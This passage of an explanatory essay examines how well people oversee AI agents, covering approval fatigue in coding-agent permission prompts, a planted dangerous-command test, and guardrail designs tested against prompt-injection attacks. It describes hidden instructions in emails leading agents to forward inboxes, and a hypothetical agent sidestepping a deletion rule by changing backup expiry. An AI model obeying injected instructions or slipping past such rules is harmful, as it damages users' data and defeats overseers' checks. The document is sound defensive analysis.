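The finished plans averaged 2.9 and 2.8 out of three for containing the essential steps, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. A reviewer who checked only for those steps would have passed nearly all of the plans.

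The volunteers were wary of asking for a complete rewrite. One compared it to "rolling a dice", because the model might break parts of the plan that already worked. Their worry was reasonable, since after a rewrite the reviewer has to check the whole plan again or trust that the rest has not changed. One volunteer asked for a display of the differences between the old and new plans.

He, Kim and colleagues also noticed that people checked less as a session went on. Early on they often recalculated results or opened the agents' logs, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. Tiredness is a likely cause, since the sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, but people may also have learned which checks were worth making. The researchers do not report how many checks people made.

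The paper's trust ratings cannot show the rise it reports alongside this decline, from 3.6 to 5.5 out of seven, because they come from two different questions. The first rating is for trust in information from language models generally, and the second is for trust in the tool's merge and split commands.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Users at work face far more decisions than these participants did. An agent may send many permission prompts an hour, each asking the user to approve one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Users rejected plans much more often, 39 percent of the time.

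Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many similar requests. Many users also set things up so that they see fewer requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, so in practice they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

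Experience changes how people supervise the agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

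Anthropic infers that new users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users did not intervene much more often than new ones.

The new and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users might have preferred automatic approval from the start. To show that experience changed them, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time.

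Not every interruption caught a mistake. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), but 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Short jobs are also easier to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1 percent of turns ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

On its public API, Anthropic found that people were involved in some way in 87 percent of agent actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications without access to any review that customers did elsewhere.

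### What an acceptance rate can show

A 97 percent acceptance rate would be alarming if a tenth of the requests were dangerous, but unremarkable if nearly all were harmless. Most of them probably were harmless. In the February analysis, only 0.8 percent of agent actions appeared to be irreversible.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and that a careful reviewer and a careless one each accept 97 percent of all requests. The careful reviewer rejects 18 harmful requests and, by mistake, 12 harmless ones. The careless reviewer rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, fewer than one harmful request.

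To tell them apart, a company would need to know which requests were harmful. It could plant a few harmful requests that cannot run and count how many of them people reject. It could also trace what happened after real approvals, though some damage takes months to appear. Reading times would help in extreme cases, since nobody can evaluate a long command in half a second. The company would also have to count the harmless requests that people refused, or someone who rejected everything would look like a perfect reviewer.

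The same caution applies to the 39 percent rejection rate for plans. Anthropic takes it as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably true. But a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different method. The storage manager might send a plan back to ask for larger savings and never notice that step 4 deletes a file the website needs. Nobody has reported what share of the rejected plans would have done harm.

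### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran a test with planted commands and described it in the August article. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew it was a study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

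Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. These results are much better evidence of approval fatigue than an acceptance rate, because every command was known to be one that testers should refuse.

Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode's reviewing model, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this still leaves 11 percent. People added very little to the model's protection. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the ones it blocked. The missed commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise.

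The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and might have approved actions they would never approve at work, such as deleting their employer's database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing that auto mode would become the default. It did not publish how many harmless commands the testers refused.

People who know that they are looking for threats seem to do better. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or blocked an agent's commands. Over more than 40,000 plays, they caught about two-thirds of the threats, but they also blocked a harmless command for freeing a network port 43 percent of the time. Employees this suspicious would block a lot of useful work, and they might not stay suspicious for long.

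One of the game's commands displayed a settings file from the user's own computer. Players split almost evenly on it, with 45.9 percent approving. Some programmers keep passwords for online services in that file and others keep nothing sensitive there, so the right answer depended on what this user kept in it. The file's owner would know that, but a stranger could not tell from the command and would have to guess.

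Anthropic's other comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. For example, if the systems flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 40 of every 10,000 automatic ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

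### False assurance

A rule that a person must approve every action may do more harm than good if people cannot review the actions as the rule assumes. The approval makes the system seem safer than it is, so a company may give an agent work it would otherwise have considered too risky. When something goes wrong, the company can also blame the user who clicked "approve", although the user had little chance of spotting the problem.

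Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one job out of 1,000. A company assumes that its staff will stop 90 percent of these attempts, and it accepts the remaining risk of one harmful job in 10,000. If the staff stop only 13.6 percent, as the testers did, the harm gets through in about one job in 1,160, more than eight times the rate the company accepted. Without the approval step, the company might have limited what the agent could access.

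Defenders of human review can reply that this is an argument against asking too often. Anthropic makes a version of this point in its February analysis, arguing that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action. On this view, review can work if requests are rare, the reviewer knows enough to judge them, and a refusal comes in time to stop the action.

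The evidence that infrequent approval requests help is fairly good. Testers did worse as the number of prompts grew, and AMBIPOM's users checked less in the later part of a session. But infrequent requests are clearly not enough, since most participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted the one plan that could not work, even though they saw only six plans each.

They might have done better if they had known more about how the agent turned steps into actions. The disputed settings file also suggests that knowledge matters, as do the many interruptions in which Claude Code's users supplied information the agent lacked. The aviation experiments suggest that general experience can't be relied on, since professional pilots also accepted poor proposals from software.

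A refusal also has to come in time, which makes the reply weaker than it seems. Some of the currency traders may have realised that a trade was missing once the agent was running, but by then they could not add a step. Interrupting the agent has the same limits as in the storage example, unless the action can be undone.

None of these experiments tested all three conditions together. The participants were online workers, research staff and paid testers, and none was approving changes to a system they were responsible for. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given how Anthropic's testers performed, that is good advice only for someone who knows the system well and has not already responded to 50 prompts that day.

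## Can the missing conditions be rebuilt for language-model agents?

A company can't give the manager with the storage bill a team of mission controllers, but it can limit what the agent can do and have software check the plan before the manager reads it. Developers have built tools for both. Most published tests of these tools measure whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. These results are good evidence that software can block certain actions, but weaker evidence that it would stop an agent from deleting the wrong files by mistake.

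### Closing the domain

The simplest limit is a short list of permitted tools. If the storage agent can list and move files but has no tool for deleting them, it can't carry out step 4 of its plan, however it interprets "unused".

In one version of this idea, a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the job needs, and software removes the rest before the agent starts. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, compared this approach with their own, finer controls on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with hidden attacks in some of the data. With tool selection alone, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks. They were testing a rival to their own system, but they explain convincingly that an agent that has to email one colleague needs the email tool, which also lets it email anyone else.

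A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system, where an agent's actions affect nothing outside it. The storage agent could delete all 400,000 files from a copy of the account while a copy of the company's website ran on what was left. The manager could then review what the plan had done instead of what the agent expected it to do. If the website failed, the manager would learn which files it needed. Copying a $2,000-a-month account for a week would cost about $460 in storage, less than the hoped-for monthly saving of $600.

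In *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, a blog post that surveys such designs, Ou (2026) mentions sandboxes that start in under a second but gives no measurement of how much harm they prevent. Ou also points out that an agent can't rehearse emails, payments or requests to other companies' services in a sandbox, because they have to reach the real service. A copy also contains only what somebody put into it. If a copy of the website lacked the price list, somebody would soon notice, but nobody would notice that it lacked a file auditors open once a year unless they remembered that the auditors use it.

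### Flight rules for tool calls

When an agent uses a tool, it sends a structured request, such as `delete_file("prices/2023.csv")`, that contains the tool's name and some details. Software can check this request against a written rule, much as JPL's software checked a rover's activities against flight rules.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and the response. A rule against deleting data without a backup could look like this:

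```
rule @no_delete_without_backup
trigger delete_file
check !has_backup
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Somebody has to write `has_backup`, a short program that might look for the file in the company's list of backups. When the agent asks to delete the 2023 price list, the software pauses the request and runs this program. If the program finds no copy, the agent has to stop. The software could instead ask the user, or run another action such as making the backup, which would interrupt less work.

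Now the agent deletes 1,000 files that do have backups, and the rule allows it. To save more money, it calls `set_expiry("backups", days=1)`, which sets the storage service to remove any backup more than a day old. This is not a call to `delete_file`, so the rule doesn't run. Overnight the service removes the backups, and the company loses both copies of all 1,000 files.

The company could keep adding rules, such as one about expiry settings and another about overwriting a file with an empty one. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, doesn't need a rule for each harmful action because it blocks every request that no rule allows. It would stop the change to the expiry setting even if nobody had thought of it. But Progent's rules can check only the details of the request, such as the folder or the recipient, and not whether a backup exists. Even with both kinds of rule, the agent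 could delete a price list that had a good backup and break the website that depends on it.

### What the rules stopped

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote a rule for each category. By their counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The researchers read the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those run. The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the experiment did not test the deletion rule.

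Their test with a household robot shows most clearly how this kind of safety can reduce useful work. Without rules, the robot carried out many dangerous instructions, including 69 percent of those that would damage property. With rules, it carried out no dangerous instructions, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

Writing the rules takes expertise, so Wang and colleagues also asked a language model, OpenAI's o1, to write them from a few examples. Its rules stopped 87 percent of the risky code. Some covered little beyond the examples, such as a rule meant to protect important configuration files that covered only those the model had seen named. Others were too broad, such as a rule that stopped the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a figure of 95.6 percent, which they describe in one place as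 the share of risky cases stopped and in another as precision, the share of stopped cases that were risky. They also report that the rules caught 71 percent of unsafe cases, so the rules may have missed anywhere from 4 to 29 percent.

Progent has a language model write a new policy for each task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the model then proposes a wider policy with tools for reading messages and posting.

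A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any request that the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval. A change that only removes permissions, such as limiting Slack posts to one recipient, takes effect automatically. Even if the model proposes a bad change, it can't give itself new permissions without approval.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded on AgentDojo under different arrangements, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

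| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy stopped most of the attacks before any human review. Human review stopped the last 1 percent, though the reviewer presumably knew this was a security test. Only 6 percent of policy updates needed approval, so a job with 50 updates would produce about three approval requests. According to Shi and colleagues, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Newer models resisted more attacks even without a policy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 6.8 percent of attacks with no policy and 0.5 percent with one.

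In these attacks, the attacker requested actions the user didn't want, such as forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger. The storage agent's worst mistakes would use permissions it needed for its job, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent such harm. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining successful attacks used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the researchers doubted that people could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

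*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. This objection applies to any set of rules, including JPL's. But JPL used one set of rules on the same vehicles for years and could correct it, which isn't possible with a policy written for a single task.

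### Checking a whole plan against a model

A plan can fail even if every request in it is allowed. For example, it might move a backup to slow storage an hour before the recovery procedure needs it. To find such faults, software has to work through the steps together, as JPL's simulations did.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models are good at suggesting plans but can't be trusted to check them. In his LLM-Modulo framework, a model proposes a plan and separate programs test it against a formal description of the domain. The programs send any faults back to the model, which tries again until a plan passes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) offers correctness guarantees "where possible", and *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) allows human experts to do the checking instead of programs.

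The model doesn't have to be very reliable for this to work. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of being valid, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one valid plan, and nobody has to read the failures. But a model may repeat the same mistake, so the real chance could be lower.

The formal description is much harder to obtain. *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) presents one for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity. Their orbits decay faster when the Sun is active, and a thruster leak may worsen each time the operators correct the orbit. The description divides the mission into a finite set of states, lists the possible actions, and gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The researchers can then calculate the chance that a strategy ever reaches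 an unsafe state, and reject the strategy if this chance is too high. A strategy with a 1 percent risk each month would have an 89 percent chance of staying safe for a year, so it would fail a 95 percent requirement.

Orbital mechanics and records of past solar cycles can supply these probabilities, but nobody has similar records of how likely an accountant is to need a particular folder. Kambhampati's framework uses language models to help experts write the description, so an organization could use one to interview each department about its files and draft a map of what depends on what. People who knew the files would have to check the map, but only once, and the organization could then reuse it for many plans, as JPL did with its model of the rover.

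### Holding the agent to what was approved

Even a well-checked plan offers little protection if the agent departs from it. One remedy is to turn the plan into a program, so that ordinary software carries out the steps and the language model can't add any.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced a system called CaMeL. In rough outline, one model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a program. To extract information from an email or document, the program passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer such as a date or a name. A hidden instruction in the email could make that answer wrong but couldn't add a step to the program.

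For the storage bill, the central part of the program could look like this:

```
for file in list_files("old-backups"):
    if days_since_read(file) > 400 and has_backup(file):
        delete_file(file)
```

The manager can now see how the program defines "unused" and ask a colleague whether 400 days is long enough. No line mentions expiry settings or version history, so the agent would have to propose a new program before it could change them. Using CaMeL this way goes beyond its original purpose of resisting hidden instructions, and it assumes that the manager can read the program or knows someone who can. The program also fixes only the steps, not the data they rely on, so if the log of file reads has gaps, it will delete files that people still use.

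*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure on AgentDojo than short tool lists and other simple defences, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires developers to change the agent's internal design.

The average covers jobs that differ widely. The system can turn a request to delete certain old files into a program straight away, but it can't do this with a request to do whatever Alice's email says, because the steps are unknown until the email has been read. It could then write a second program and ask for approval again, but a job with many such discoveries would need many approvals. Any mistakes in a fixed program also persist until the job ends.

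### Asking only when it matters

An agent could send reviewers fewer requests by asking only before steps that are hard or impossible to undo. Ou's post describes a 2025 study in which asking at these points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it to being asked about every step or only at the end. These figures are second-hand and measure speed and preference, not whether people caught more mistakes.

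Someone has to decide which steps are irreversible, and the answer can change during a job. Turning off version history should need approval, even though it deletes nothing itself and an administrator can turn it back on with one click, because deletions made in the meantime are permanent. The agent's own opinion is a poor guide. Ou cites a layered oversight system in which review was often triggered where agents had expressed high confidence.

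Being able to undo a step also costs money. If the whole $600 monthly saving came from deleting files, keeping them recoverable for 30 days would use up the first month's saving, and 30 days would be too short for the auditors' annual file. Keeping everything for a year would use up the first year's saving of $7,200. If the company instead moved the files to storage at a tenth of the price, a year's protection would cost $720 and it would still save $6,480. The manager could then approve the move without knowing about the auditors, because they would complain while the file still existed.

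This is the closest equivalent to a parked rover, since a mistake does little harm before people notice it. It doesn't work for payments, emails, or files that the website currently needs.

### Who should read the plan?

The storage manager isn't an expert on most of the files, but the company employs people who are. If the files sit in 200 folders split evenly among 20 teams, the agent could ask each team to review its own ten. At six minutes a folder, each team would spend an hour, for a total of 20 hours. At $50 an hour, the review would cost $1,000, which is less than two months of savings. This would also divide the review among people with different knowledge, as the rover team did.

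This seems the most promising way to supply expertise, though none of these works measures whether such reviewers catch more bad plans. Qualifications alone didn't protect the airline pilots from poor routes, but a team that receives a list of its own files can at least answer a question about them without understanding how the agent works.

Software could screen plans first, so that people read only the suspicious ones, but it doesn't yet seem good at this. Ou reports that Huang and colleagues, who built a screening tool called Safiron, found in October 2025 that existing safety software was less than 60 percent accurate at detecting risks in plans. If half the test plans were risky, guessing would score 50 percent. Anthropic's reviewing model did much better on the planted commands, but those were specific and clearly dangerous. A plan that says "delete unused files" gives software as little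 information as it gives the manager.

A weak screen can leave people worse off. If 20 of 1,000 plans were harmful, a screen that judged 60 percent of both harmful and harmless plans correctly would flag 12 harmful plans and 392 harmless ones, and let the other eight harmful plans through unread. People would have to search 404 plans for the 12 harmful ones, and would probably learn to ignore the warnings. A screen that caught 90 percent of harmful plans and wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless ones would send people 67 plans, 18 of them harmful. People might read those properly, but two harmful plans would still get through.

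### How rover teams approved a plan that could change

Spacecraft teams had to rethink approval when they let onboard software choose when to carry out activities. Since October 2023, an onboard planner has controlled Perseverance's routine days. Operators used to send a fixed timeline, with spare time in case an activity ran long. They now send a set of activities with permitted time windows, ordering requirements and power limits, and mark some activities as optional, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. If a drive finishes early, the rover can start its next activity sooner or fit in an optional one.

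The reviewers therefore approve a range of possible days. The team first intended to simulate many of them and fix any that went badly before sending the plan. It found that simulating the most likely day was generally enough, because the team had limited how much the days could differ. The rover could change the timing and sometimes the order of its activities, but a day planned for driving could not turn into a day of drilling. The flight software also kept its own fault protection.

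By March 2025, the team had not gone back to fixed timelines for routine planning, though it still used them in safe mode and for software updates. A one-sol plan took less than six hours on average, about an hour less than when the new system began. Before the change, the team had written down what would make it switch back, such as a run of overlong shifts or odd behaviour in the heating.

The new system was harder to understand when it went wrong. The team used three power models that it had not reconciled, and workarounds in the heating software sometimes made the rover appear to disobey the laws of physics. Experienced operators lost confidence when they met unfamiliar failures. Hazelrig and colleagues built and ran the system, so their account of its success is not independent, but they are frank about these problems.

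Future spacecraft may need more freedom. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) designed tools for a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. During a short flyby, the spacecraft might see a plume erupting from Triton. It couldn't stop and wait, so it would have to decide whether to photograph the plume before anyone on Earth could reply. Operators would rank their goals and attach conditions, such as photographing a known plume only if it was still there. Software would then simulate many possible flybys and group the results, so the team could see how likely each observation was before approving the goals.

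Six people from JPL, two of them members of the research team, tried this over three days. A facilitator operated mock-ups of the tools for them, with results based on 10,000 simulated outcomes. The participants generally managed to plan the flyby and interpret the data that came back.

They also began to debate the order of the observations, whereas the rover scientists had debated which ones to cut. They kept every observation on the list because nobody could be sure where the spacecraft would run out of time or power. One scientist accepted a new observation that lowered the chance of getting an existing one from almost 100 percent to 70 percent, and felt that this had compromised the original, though it was still likely to happen. Another was annoyed that a 2 percent chance of making all three observations appeared only in the later, more detailed simulations, by which time a team might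 have spent a month arguing about which to give up. Some found the probabilities rather arbitrary because they described places that nobody knew much about, and the mission planner replied that planning is like that.

The researchers called the results broadly favourable, but they didn't plant a dangerous goal to see whether anyone would object. They did add a camera fault, after which the spacecraft photographed only the lower-ranked of two existing targets. Any departure from a fixed timeline suggests a fault, but when a spacecraft is allowed to choose, operators have to work out whether an odd result like this one was a fault or a reasonable decision. To do that, they need a record of what the software knew when it made the choice.

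The storage manager could approve goals and limits too. The goal might be to save $600 a month, with a rule that keeping the website running matters more than any saving. The agent might be allowed to work only in three named folders, delete no more than 1,000 files a day, and change no settings. It could then choose the order of the work and respond to what it found. But the manager would have no equivalent of the 10,000 simulated flybys to show what the agent might do within those limits, so the limits would have to be tight.

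### Is a restricted agent still worth having?

People use language-model agents partly to avoid specifying everything in advance. If a company has to list the tools, write the rules, map the files and approve a program, it has done much of the work it wanted the agent to do. An engineer could write the same ten-line program and run it without an agent. Shi and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they note that a policy loose enough for every task would be too broad to block attacks, and that one written for a single task wouldn't suit any other.

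Defenders of restrictions can point out that the agents lost little usefulness in the tests. The robot could still do most of its safe tasks, and Progent's agents did about as well as before. A rule can also cover many cases, so people don't have to write a new one for every job. One of Wang and colleagues' rules, about what the robot could pour liquid onto, prevented 96 different hazards. Restrictions can also make it practical to give a machine some freedom. Perseverance's team could let the rover rearrange its day because the team had ruled out the changes that would have been hardest to review.

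The defenders' figures come from tests whose tools and tasks were listed in advance. AgentDojo's agents send messages, book flights and make payments, and a short policy can describe most of what such jobs need. Such tests can't measure how much usefulness a company would lose on work whose steps nobody knows yet, where an open-ended agent should be most valuable.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of freedom, since an agent can be free in how it investigates but closely restricted in what it changes. An agent investigating the storage bill could read logs, compare prices, question departments and try ten different plans on a copy of the account without permission to change the real one. The company would lose some speed because somebody would have to approve the final changes, and it would still have to decide what the agent could read. It would lose much more speed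 if the job required constant changes to a live system, such as keeping a website running during a failure. The agent would then need to act before anyone could review its plan, and the company would have to rely on limits it had set beforehand, as JPL does for a landing.
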